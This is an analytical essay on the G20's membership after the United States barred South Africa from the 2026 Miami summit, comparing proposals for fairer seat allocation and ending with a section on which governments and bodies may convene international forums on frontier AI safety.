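Ukraine's omission shows how loosely the host uses the idea of membership. The News International's *Ukraine faces a new diplomatic setback ahead of G20 summit* (2026) reports that Ukraine's embassy in Washington confirmed it had no invitation. Trump's adviser Alex Bruesewitz explained the omission by saying that Ukraine "is not a member" and that Russia is a founding one. Averre replied that none of the guests is a member and that South Africa is also a founding member.

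### What did the other members do?

Within a day of Trump's announcement, Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the G20 was a format "we should not diminish unnecessarily" (Skolimowski, Martin and Cele, *Trump’s G-20 at his Miami golf resort will be an invite-only event*, 2025). In October 2026 he called on the United States to invite South Africa to Miami.

Others probably agreed with him. *Прошли демаршем* (Kostina 2026), an article in the pro-government Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported that most G20 countries opposed the American attempt to isolate South Africa and feared for the group's legitimacy. The report is plausible, though Russian newspapers tend to favor stories of American isolation. However, no member appears to have made its attendance conditional on South Africa's. Rubio's figure of 34 is the exact total if all 20 remaining members, including the two unions, attend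 with 14 guests.

Skolimowski and his colleagues saw at once that members would have to either accept the insult and attend, or show solidarity and risk American tariffs or technology embargoes. South Africa made the choice easier in December 2025 by saying that it was ready to wait out the year and did not expect other countries to lobby for it. Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked about Merz's appeal in October 2026, Roelf Meyer, the South African ambassador in Washington, answered that his government had moved on and was already talking to Britain, the next host. This was sensible for a country with so much else at stake in Washington, but it also meant that no other government had to find out how the United States would respond to a show of solidarity.

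At the foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta on 30 October, European representatives refused to pose for the group photograph with Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, and the Americans dropped it. *Who Gets a Seat at the G20?* (Sunny K S, 2026) adds that Australia and Canada also objected. A few members could therefore still make the host change its plans on a smaller matter by refusing to take part. As far as anyone has reported, they did not do the same over South Africa's absence.

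### Russia in 2014 and 2022

The G8 had earlier excluded Russia, which is also a G20 member. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the other seven members met in The Hague on 24 March, suspended Russia, and moved that year's summit from Sochi to Brussels. Like the G20, the G8 had no charter, and the exclusion worked because all seven agreed to it.

The G20 was different because several members supported Russia, or at least opposed its exclusion. Australia was to host the Brisbane summit that November, and its foreign minister, Julie Bishop, had suggested that Putin might be kept away. On the same day as the G7's decision, and in the same city, the foreign ministers of the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) replied in a joint statement, issued by South Africa as the group's chair. They said that the "custodianship" of the G20 belonged to all its members equally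 and that "no one Member State can unilaterally determine its nature and character". Australia's prime minister, Tony Abbott, later accepted that his country had no right to turn a member away, and Putin went to Brisbane.

In 2022 President Biden's call to remove Russia from the G20 failed when China objected. Indonesia, that year's host, at least partly satisfied both camps by keeping Putin on the list and inviting Ukraine as a guest. Putin sent Lavrov instead, and President Zelensky presented a ten-point peace plan to the leaders by video.

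Only five members wrote the 2014 statement, so it was never a G20 rule, but two hosts treated it as one. The United States has now done what the statement said no member could do. Russia, which the statement had protected, is still sending Lavrov to Miami.

In 2022 a sizeable group of members wanted Russia out but could not remove it, while in 2026 a single government kept South Africa out although most of the others seem to have disagreed. The obvious difference is that in 2026 the government that wanted the exclusion was also the host. The host's size matters too. Australia, the 2014 host, could not easily defy China, India and Brazil together, whereas few governments want to find out what the United States would do if they defied it. South Africa also has the smallest economy of the 19 member countries, so a host would lose less by excluding it than by excluding Russia.

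### Membership without an invitation

By custom, changing the G20's membership requires a consensus, while the host alone can invite guests. The consensus custom has held for both removing and adding members. South Africa is still a member, and Poland is still a guest a year after Rubio promised it a rightful place. Averre reports that the Trump administration still wants to "get the ball rolling" on permanent membership for Poland.

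It is unclear whether consensus must include the member facing expulsion. If it must, no member can be expelled against its will. The G8's example suggests that in practice expulsion requires the agreement of every other member, and South Africa could count on at least one of them to object. Its officials still worried in 2025 that the United States would try to remove it altogether.

South Africa could not help draft texts or block them, and for a year it had no access to the other leaders in the one setting where it formally counts as their equal. It also lost the previous host's customary place in the troika. A country whose finance minister could not get into an IMF meeting would still have its quota, its votes and a director on the board. But the G20 has no votes, budget or staff, so a member that cannot attend loses nearly everything a seat provides.

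The ban expires with the presidency, which may be South Africa's best protection. Britain takes over for 2027 and holds its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November. South Africa says it will attend. According to Reuters, Britain has privately indicated that it plans to invite the heads of the IMF and the World Bank too. But South Africa's participation will still depend on the host's decision, as it did under the United States in 2026.

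### Would a charter have helped?

A written right to attend would have given Merz a text to cite and made the ban a breach of an agreement rather than just of custom. But the practice Trump was breaking was already clear to everyone, so clearer wording alone would probably not have stopped him.

The usual objection to relying on such a text is that the host controls its borders, as the UN has found. Under a 1947 agreement, the United States must let people with business at the UN's headquarters reach it, whatever its relations with their governments. It still refused visas to the Palestinian leaders Yasser Arafat in 1988 and Mahmoud Abbas in 2025, and neither got to New York. The General Assembly worked around both refusals by vote, moving its debate to Geneva to hear Arafat and letting Abbas speak by video.

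Because the G20 takes no votes, a useful charter would need a clause that applied automatically. If a host refused a member, the meeting would move elsewhere or the next country in line would take the chair. Video attendance alone would not be enough, because the host also decides who is connected. Visas may not have been the real obstacle in 2026. Meyer said in October that South Africa would attend the B20, the G20's business forum, in Washington the following month, so his government evidently expected its delegates to be admitted.

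A charter could also have made some members less secure. In April 2022, six weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly used a written rule to suspend Russia from the UN's Human Rights Council. Eleven of the 19 G20 countries voted for the suspension, China and Russia voted against, and six, including South Africa, abstained. If the G20 had had the same rule, which requires two-thirds of those voting, those votes would have been enough to suspend Russia. Governments that expect to be unpopular one day have good reason to prefer a club in which nobody can be voted out, even if a hostile host can lock them out for a year.

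## Could seats be allotted by a fairer rule?

In 2025 South Africa's presidency surveyed the G20's governments on how the group had worked since 2008. Its *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025) found that five of the 20 members that answered thought the group's representation needed improvement, compared with four of the seven guests. Several members wanted a clear process for considering new applications, but the report does not recommend one. Anyone proposing a fairer rule would therefore have to persuade governments that mostly see little wrong with the present list.

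Reformers have proposed several rules for allotting seats. They disagree about who should sit, who should choose the members and whom the members should answer to. Some of their plans need far more governments to agree than others.

### Shared seats

Jack Boorman, a former IMF official, argued in 2011 that constituencies would give excluded countries "a buy-in that doesn't exist at the moment", as Ogier reported. A government has more reason to carry out an agreement if it helped choose the representative who made it and can complain to that person afterwards.

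*The new Global Economic Council* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2011) sets out the most detailed plan of this kind. It would replace the G20 with a council of 25 chairs and give the boards of the IMF and the World Bank the same 25 constituencies. The Stiglitz Commission had left such details open for the council it proposed. Unlike the commission, Vestergaard and Wade preferred to build on the IMF and the World Bank, because they saw little hope of making the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) fit for the purpose.

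Their formula divides the world into Africa, Asia, Europe, and the Americas with Australasia. Each region gets four seats whatever its wealth. The formula divides the other nine seats according to each region's share of world output, using a weighted average of output at market exchange rates (60 percent) and at purchasing power parity (40 percent), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. On 2009 figures, Africa got four seats and the other regions seven each. On 2026 figures, Asia's share of output is about 40 percent, up from 34, and Europe's is about 25 percent, down from 29. This change would move one seat from Europe to Asia, giving Asia eight and Europe six.

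Within each region, governments would form their own groups and compete for the seats:

1. Groups of exactly three countries compete for "narrow" seats, of which Africa has one and every other region two. The groups with the largest combined output win.
2. Groups of five to 17 countries compete for all but one of the remaining seats, again by combined output.
3. The countries left over share the region's last seat.
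4. Each constituency elects its chair, with votes in proportion to output. It must arrange some rotation, but can limit this to the deputies.

New negotiations would follow every five years or so.

The competition could produce surprises. In one of the paper's examples for Europe, Germany, France and the Netherlands take one narrow seat, and Italy, Russia and Turkey take the other. Britain, Spain and Poland come third and get nothing. Britain then has to look for a larger group, perhaps with Ireland, Croatia, Cyprus and Ukraine.

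Every country holding a chair would answer to at least two other governments, but some would need their partners' support much more than others. In the German group, Germany's 2009 output was $3,202 billion and its partners' was $3,203 billion, so the partners together could just outvote it. If the United States joined Canada and Australia, it would have about 87 percent of the votes and could ignore them both. The plan allows the United States, China and Japan to keep their chairs permanently.

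Africa would also have little room, since its 54 states exactly fill one seat of three countries and three seats of 17. An African seat would represent 13 or 14 states on average, compared with five or six in the Americas and Australasia.

### One formula, worked through

Javier Solana, formerly the European Union's foreign policy chief, and two colleagues at a Spanish research centre suggested a simpler rule in *From G20 to global leadership* (Solana, Saz-Carranza and Rueda, 2020). The rule adds each country's percentage share of world income to its percentage share of world population. The 19 countries with the highest totals would get permanent seats. Five more seats would go to the regions, either to countries that take turns or to regional organisations.

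Nigeria, for example, has about 2.9 percent of the world's people and 0.3 percent of its output, for a total of 3.2. Using the IMF's output estimates for 2026 and UN population projections to repeat the sum for every country gives the same 19 countries as the paper's calculation for 2019. Fifteen of them already have G20 seats. The table shows the eight countries whose position would change.

| Country | Result | Combined share, 2019 | Combined share, 2026 (approximate) |
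|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Gains a seat | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Nigeria | Gains a seat | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Bangladesh | Gains a seat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Spain | Gains a seat | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Australia | Loses its seat | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Saudi Arabia | Loses its seat | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Argentina | Loses its seat | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| South Africa | Loses its seat | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The formula rewards size, and it gives a percentage point of world population the same weight as a percentage point of world income. More than four-fifths of Bangladesh's score comes from population. The exchange would raise the 19 countries' share of world population from about 56 to about 63 percent and lower their share of world output by only about one percentage point, so it is an improvement on the formula's terms. But the formula does nothing for small countries, however rich they are or however exposed to others' decisions.

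Small countries would depend on the five regional seats. If those seats followed the UN's regional groups and rotated among countries, the 174 states outside the top 19 would share them as follows.

| UN regional group | Countries with permanent seats | States sharing the rotating seat |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Nigeria | 53 |
| Asia-Pacific | Bangladesh, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea | 47 |
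| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Mexico | 31 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | 22 |
| Western Europe and others | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Turkey, United States | 21 |

With one-year terms and strict turns, an African state would sit once every 53 years. With two-year terms, as on the UN Security Council, it would wait more than a century. Africa would still have two seats, but a country elected for a year need not consult anyone, whereas the African Union at least has to agree a position with its members. Giving the regional seats to organisations would avoid this problem where a suitable organisation exists.

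Vestergaard and Wade criticised an earlier version, which Rueda had helped propose in 2009, for much the same reason. About 35 states would have shared each regional seat, while constituencies at the IMF and the World Bank averaged about ten. The World Bank was then trying to keep its constituencies to 16 countries because consultation in larger ones was hard to manage.

A formula is also neutral only if it was chosen neutrally. Solana and colleagues describe a variant that seats any country with at least 2 percent of either world income or world population. They list 11 countries that pass, but by their own figures Italy and Bangladesh pass too. Russia fell just short on both measures in 2019, although it had passed a similar test ten years earlier. A government that lost its seat this way would question the choice of 2 percent.

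### Keeping the members and adding other voices

Wade co-wrote a much milder plan in *G20 is too elite. Economists can be a fix* (Bradlow and Wade, 2025). It would let every member keep its seat but oblige members to consult their neighbours through regional groups, modelled on the Financial Stability Board's regional consultative groups. Bradlow and Wade wanted South Africa to work with the African Union to set up the first such group for the G20 and then report its views to the other members.

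The paper claims only a "limited form" of representation and accountability for this arrangement, which is about right. Smaller members such as Argentina could speak with more authority if they had consulted their region first. But non-members would still have no vote or veto, and the board's groups do not cover every country. The plan's great advantage is that nobody would lose anything under it. Even so, the recommendations in the G20's review six months later do not mention it.

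Others would give seats to more regional organisations, as the European and African Unions already have. A paper for T20 India (2023), the think tanks' group during India's presidency, suggested this for ASEAN and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC). Alberto Fernández, then Argentina's president, also asked for a CELAC seat just before the New Delhi summit, according to MercoPress' *Argentine president suggests Celac joins G20* (2023). Those two seats would bring in 40 of the 97 unrepresented states and leave out 57, including all those in the Pacific, Central Asia and the Middle East.

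ASEAN has a better claim to a seat than CELAC. Its region has more than 670 million people (The Diplomat, *The Global Table Is Set. Where is ASEAN's Chair?*, 2025), and G20 hosts have customarily invited its chair. However, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Indonesia Should Advocate for Full ASEAN Membership to the G20* notes doubts about whether ASEAN can meet the needs of its own region first. CELAC is much less ready. It has no permanent secretariat, though its outgoing president, Ralph Gonsalves, asked the 33 members to create one, and it has missed several of its annual summits (Chance, 2024). Even the African Union, which had a permanent Commission when it joined the G20, struggled to staff the meetings.

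Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal had no regional body comparable to ASEAN when Vestergaard and Wade wrote, and a South Asian body that included India would have trouble agreeing on a position. Constituencies avoid these problems because governments choose their own partners and need no existing organisation. A more modest idea from T20 Brasil, the 2024 think tanks' group, is a "Regional 20" through which regional blocs would advise the G20 and coordinate projects. It would suit organisations that are not ready for a seat, but the G20 already has 13 advisory groups and many G20 members want fewer.

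### A summit of the UN and the G20

Another approach would keep the G20's membership as it is but have its leaders meet with countries outside the group. A commission led by Madeleine Albright, a former US Secretary of State, and Ibrahim Gambari, a former Nigerian foreign minister, developed the idea in 2015. In 2021 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a summit every two years between the G20, the 54 members of ECOSOC and the heads of the international financial institutions.

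Johnson, Larik and Ponzio, in *Biennial UN-G20+ Summit*, wanted to go further and include all 193 UN members. They objected that ECOSOC contains only about a quarter of them and has little political weight. They proposed holding the summit in September, when leaders come to New York for the General Assembly, and creating a small secretariat to publish regular reports on whether governments had kept their promises.

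The UN's members did the opposite. By July 2024, the draft of the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging agreement they were negotiating for that September, welcomed a biennial summit but described it as a link between the UN and the financial institutions and did not mention the G20. The final wording, quoted in the United Nations' *Action 48*, has governments "note with appreciation" the initiative rather than "welcome" it.

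The first summit took place on 24 September 2025, during the Assembly's week of leaders' speeches. It addressed how to finance the UN's development goals, according to the United Nations' *First Biennial Summit for a sustainable, inclusive and resilient global economy* (2025). IISD reported that the participants included the heads of the IMF and the World Bank, and that the G7, the G20, small island states and the least developed countries were represented. Guterres called it "networked, inclusive multilateralism in practice", according to a UN transcript. The original plan would have brought the G20's leaders as a body together with other governments, but at this summit the G20 was one of several groupings represented.

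IISD reported that Guterres later said the summit had helped to make the financial system more inclusive, but the summit was his own proposal. On a two-year cycle, the next one would be in 2027. His term ends in December 2026, so it will need his successor's support.

The table compares the designs.

| Design | Who sits | Who chooses them | Whom they answer to | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
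| Global Economic Council (Vestergaard and Wade) | 25 chairs, each for 3 to 17 states | Groups of states in each region, with votes by output | Their constituency | G20 members and the IMF's, where the United States has a veto |
| Formula and regional seats (Solana and colleagues) | 19 large countries and 5 regional seats | The formula, and the regions | The 19 answer only to their own citizens | All G20 members, including those that would lose |
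| Consultative groups (Bradlow and Wade) | The present members | Nobody new | Their neighbours, but only informally | The members that take part |
| More regional seats | The present members, ASEAN and CELAC | Each organisation | Its member states | All G20 members |
| UN-G20 summit (Johnson and colleagues) | All UN members and the heads of institutions | Each government | All the others, through public reports | The UN's members, and G20 leaders willing to come |

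### Would a fairer council be too slow?

Defenders of the present format worry most that changing it would slow the G20 down. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that small groups are effective because they are exclusive, and that each new member makes interests diverge further. It warns that expansion could turn the G20 into a stage for tokenism. But the article refers to a few "closely aligned actors", which describes the G7 much better than a group containing the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

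The defenders also get little support from the number of participants. A council of 25 chairs would be smaller than the Miami summit, where the United States expects 34 countries. Most sherpas complained in the G20's review that the growing number of guests made sessions longer and left members less time to talk. Shared seats would give more countries a representative with fewer people in the room.

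The main drawback of a council is that a chair who speaks for 17 governments must consult them and so cannot promise anything overnight, which could have mattered in the autumn of 2008. A council might let its chairs act first in an emergency and explain themselves afterwards, though Vestergaard and Wade do not provide for this. They reply that the G20 works well only in emergencies. At other times, they say, its unanimity rule lets it agree on little beyond rhetoric, whereas a council could vote. Bradford and Coulibaly, who admire the G20, also leave open how much of its early success came from the urgency of the crisis. Three-quarters of members told the review that the group had become less effective over time.

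Under a voting rule, a majority could have adopted the paragraphs on trade and debt that China blocked in Asheville, but it could not have made China carry them out. The authors expect that chairs would usually reach a consensus anyway, knowing that a vote was possible.

### Who would be heard, and who would give way?

Bolivia shares its seat at the IMF with Argentina, Chile, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. If the six stayed together under Vestergaard and Wade's rules, Argentina would have close to half of the votes for the chair and Bolivia less than 5 percent. At the IMF, a director must also cast all of a constituency's votes the same way, so a member that disagrees with its partners cannot have its dissent counted.

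The proposed answer is to make rotation and consultation compulsory and to let countries change partners every five years. Bolivia's threat to leave a group would be weak, since groups win seats by their combined output and Bolivia would add very little to it. The proposal would also set basic votes at 10 percent of the total at the IMF, the World Bank and the council. Split equally among countries, these alone would give Bolivia about 0.05 percent of all votes. That is a small share, but the chair of its group would at least have a duty to consult it.

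The harder problem is that current members would have to approve their own demotion. The G20 changes its membership by consensus, so Argentina or Saudi Arabia could block a formula that removed it. Raising the basic votes would mean amending the IMF's founding treaty, which takes 85 percent of the votes, so the United States could block that with its share of more than 16 percent. Vestergaard and Wade concede that the G7 countries are very unlikely to push for their plan.

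They reply that institutions tend to stay the same for long periods and then change suddenly in a crisis. John Maynard Keynes, the British economist, began work on a new monetary system in 1940, four years before governments met at Bretton Woods to found the IMF, and his design was ready when they wanted one. This is a good reason to prepare a plan in advance. But in the 2008 crisis governments turned to the G20, which already existed, and they did not adopt the council that the Stiglitz Commission proposed the following year.

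States can form consultative groups without such a crisis. Britain could start one with Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the other European states outside the EU during its 2027 presidency, without needing approval from any other G20 member.

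## Who may convene an international club on AI?

Making the G20 fairer requires persuading its present members to give something up, but artificial intelligence has no established club to reform. Since 2023 several governments and the UN have called meetings on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, but none has become the premier forum on the subject. The founders of an AI club could still settle in advance the questions that G7 officials left open when they created the G20 in 1999.

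| Initiative | Convener | Who joined | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima process, 2023 | Japan, chairing the G7 | The G7 and the EU, then a supporting group of 49 countries and regions by May 2024 | China |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Four G20 countries: Argentina, Mexico, Russia, South Africa |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | 27 countries and the EU | China |
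| Paris summit, February 2025 | France and India | About 60 countries, including China | The United States and Britain |
| Delhi summit, February 2026 | India | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Roughly 100 other UN members |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Norway and Finland | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | The United States and China |
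| Paris Call, November 2026 | France | Six countries and ten companies at launch | The United States, China, Google and Meta |

### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain began the series of summits on its own initiative, without asking the UN General Assembly's permission. In September 2023 its deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the Assembly about an AI Safety Summit that November, at which nations could "understand [AI], govern it, harness its potential and contain its risks", as UN News' *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* (2023) reported. Britain also chose the guests. Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, 15 were among the G20's 19 member states. The other 13 included Singapore, Switzerland, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but none came from the Caribbean, Central Asia or the Pacific islands.

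Before the summit, Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged her successor Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation. Sunak replied that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage the leading AI powers. Trade unions and campaign groups complained that the summit included technology companies but left out the people AI would affect most. China sent a vice minister and signed the summit's declaration. Village Voice News (2023) quoted Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, as saying that countries now agreed to look at the risks "not just independently but collectively". But the next day, ten countries and the EU agreed, without China, on government testing of new models.

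GZERO Media's *Bletchley leaders gather in Seoul* described the next meeting as a mini summit with many delegates online. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, made safety commitments there, but China's government did not sign the ministers' statement. At the third meeting, in Paris the following February, the United States refused to sign the statement, and so did Britain, which had started the series. The American vice president, J.D. Vance, warned against excessive regulation, and the British government thought the statement contained too little about national security and about how governance would work in practice.

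Delhi hosted the first of these AI summits to be held in a developing country. Both the United States and China endorsed its declaration, probably because it relied on voluntary initiatives. The series has no members, so a host cannot exclude one as the United States excluded South Africa from the G20, but no one has a right to attend either. Hosting is at least more open than in the G20, since Switzerland, which has no G20 seat, is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

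In the Hiroshima process, by contrast, a small club wrote the rules and others joined afterwards. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Japan then set up a "Friends Group" for governments that supported the process. The governments that joined could discuss how to apply the code but had not helped to write it, so their position is much like that of guests at a G20 summit.

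### Two open calls

Jonas Gahr Støre called the G20 a self-appointed group in 2010, but he has since convened a group that is also self-appointed. He and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal in September 2026, just before the General Assembly's week of leaders' speeches. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Seven of those countries have neither a G20 seat nor a regional union representing them there. South Africa, which the United States kept out of the G20's meetings that year, also signed.

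The appeal is consistent with what Støre said in 2010 because its signatories claim no authority over anyone else. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Under that plan, a body created by the UN's members would have the right to call the meeting. Thirty-two states had signed by 20 November, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

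President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call on 9 November at a meeting in the Élysée Palace, with about 50 people joining by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026, The Next Web) lists France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as the six countries that signed. The ten companies that signed included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but his government did not sign.

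The signatories promised to work on a common way of evaluating frontier models, to publish the non-sensitive results and to warn each other about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build ways to shut down their own models. But they agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

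According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the text "remains open to new endorsements". Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) soon added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list of endorsers, and two weeks after the launch Macron counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders. Applicants did not have to lobby the existing signatories one by one, as Poland has had to do in the G20, but latecomers such as Sierra Leone could only endorse a finished text.

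In a video message to a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Macron also argued that agreeing to the Call's principles should be a condition for access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Signatories need nobody else's consent as long as they bind only themselves, but a government that closed its market to companies that had not signed would be putting pressure on outsiders, much as the G20's governments did in the 2009 tax campaign. If many governments applied the same conditions together, a country whose companies had to comply could fairly ask who wrote them, even though France may well have the right to set conditions for its own market.

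### The UN's panel and its Dialogue

In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI reported that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. These initiatives included the G20's AI principles of 2019 and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Only the G7 members had joined all seven.

That count is now out of date, if only because the Delhi summit drew in many more countries. Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that 111 of the countries at a UN meeting that July had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He was counting participation rather than signatures, which the advisory body had counted. His statement can hardly be literally true, because every UN member could take part when the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. He presumably meant meetings devoted to governing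 AI, in which case the two figures are close.

The July meeting was the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all UN members. The General Assembly created the Dialogue in August 2025, along with an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to UN News (2025), the panel gives evidence-based guidance and reports to the Dialogue each year. The Stiglitz Commission had wanted a similar panel for the world economy in 2009, but governments agreed only to consider it. Governments, companies and researchers attended the July session in Geneva, where the AI panel warned in its preliminary report that safeguards were failing to keep up with the technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

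In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, almost exactly what Sammis had said about finance in 2009. This time the objection failed, because the Assembly could appoint advisers by majority vote without American agreement, which it would need to inspect a laboratory in California.

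Guterres went further at the Barbados summit, which the UN and the Barbadian government held jointly in Bridgetown. He asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He said the UN had the legitimacy to lead because it was the only body that represented the whole world. Before the summit, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described the framework more modestly. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said, but something countries could use to build their own safety institutions.

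The UN would therefore offer shared measures and testing methods that governments could adopt, rather than binding rules for everyone. That makes the proposal easier to accept, but it leaves open how oversight could be independent of governments and companies that had not agreed to it. Guterres's successor will have to complete the work, and the change of leadership could hurt the proposal, as a change of General Assembly president hurt the Stiglitz Commission's proposals in 2009.

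### What developing countries are asking for

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that small states often had no chance to "share perspective in the rules that affect them". But her most specific demands concerned companies rather than seats for small states. When asked, she agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale.

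Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, can set such a condition only if the seller would rather comply than lose the customer. It would do much better if many governments asked for the same clause, and a meeting open to all of them is a sensible place to arrange that. This practical argument for the UN route doesn't depend on any theory of legitimacy.

In The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026), the Bahamas' innovation minister, Sebastian Bastian, called for small island states to have a part in global AI initiatives "from the outset", and warned that access to the technology would mean little without the capacity to use it. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica's Paula Bogantes Zamora, who co-chaired a session of the Global Dialogue, thought there were already enough AI principles but no shared method of proving that anyone was carrying them out.

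Other requests were for resources. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of processors to give each country a basic level of computing power. Gill, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries had 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries had six. According to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, Mottley believes that a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. A seat at a summit would not give a country that ability, just as the African Union's G20 seat did not supply the staff to use it.

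The G20 has offered some help of this kind. Under South Africa's presidency in 2025, it launched an AI Initiative for Africa with the African Union and UNESCO, which is meant to train 15,000 civil servants and 5,000 judicial staff, according to the G20 Research Group's *Successes of South Africa's G20 Presidency (Highlights)* (2025). It is too early to know how many people will be trained. Members made less progress on policy, and the task force on AI ended with a chair's statement instead of an agreed text.

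### Who has the better claim?

Sunak invited China on the grounds that the leading AI powers have to be there. The figures support him. Bogantes Zamora told the Dialogue that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The two countries account for 88 percent of the models but only about two-fifths of world economic output. The count depends on who decides which models are notable, and it does not measure how capable they are, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. No agreement among the other 191 UN members could slow the training of the most advanced models if the United States and China ignored it.

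This shows that the United States and China have to take part, but not that they, or anyone else with advanced laboratories, should decide who else does. They also don't need a club to act. Washington can regulate the American companies by itself, and faster than any summit could. When President Trump gathered technology executives in September 2026, they instead signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

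EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported Guterres's view that countries exposed to AI's risks should have a voice in decisions about it. The complaint that most states are missing from the G20 rests on the same principle, but the principle applies differently to AI. Singapore objected in 2009 to something that G20 governments did to it, whereas Barbados is worried about AI products that reach it whatever any summit decides, and would mostly welcome stricter rules for the companies that make them.

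A small club that imposed strict safety tests on its own companies would therefore benefit outsiders and would hardly need their consent. Outsiders could still reasonably object if the tests overlooked their problems. The UN's scientific panel has pointed out that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Barbadian officials would probably think to test for this, which officials in Paris or Washington might overlook.

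Macron and Støre chose a middle course, in which a few governments start and the rest may join. The main argument for it is speed. UN members agreed in September 2024 to create the scientific panel and the Dialogue, and the Dialogue first met almost two years later. Macron got his declaration signed in a day. But for this approach to be fair, later members need to know how to join and what they may change after joining. Both appeals meet the first condition, at least for governments willing to endorse them. Neither text explains how later signatories could revise it, which would matter much more if governments adopted Macron's idea about market access.

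The case for a universal body is strongest where rules apply to everyone, as Bhattacharya said of the G20. But universal membership would not bring in the United States, which has the most AI companies. EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) reported in October that the White House opposed global governance of AI altogether. China favours it. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, and its premier, Li Qiang, warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Excluded states make the same argument, but China is excluded from very little and would host the new organisation.

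### Could the G20 be the club?

In September 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and seek a common set of global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting this agreement ahead of an AI law of its own, despite pressure from Parliament.

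The proposed text, the Manchester Compact, has four parts: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. No other government was obliged to accept it when EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) described it on 30 November. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was due to propose standards before the Miami summit. The Manchester summit is at the end of November 2027, about when Guterres's year ends, so the two efforts could easily compete.

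The G20's great advantage here is that the United States and China already belong, so Britain need not defend inviting either. The African Union is also a member. But every member has to accept the wording. If the White House keeps to its position, Burnham could end up with a text too vague to object to, or with a chair's statement like South Africa's. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing". Britain could collect signatures from willing governments, but the result would resemble the Paris Call rather than a G20 decision.

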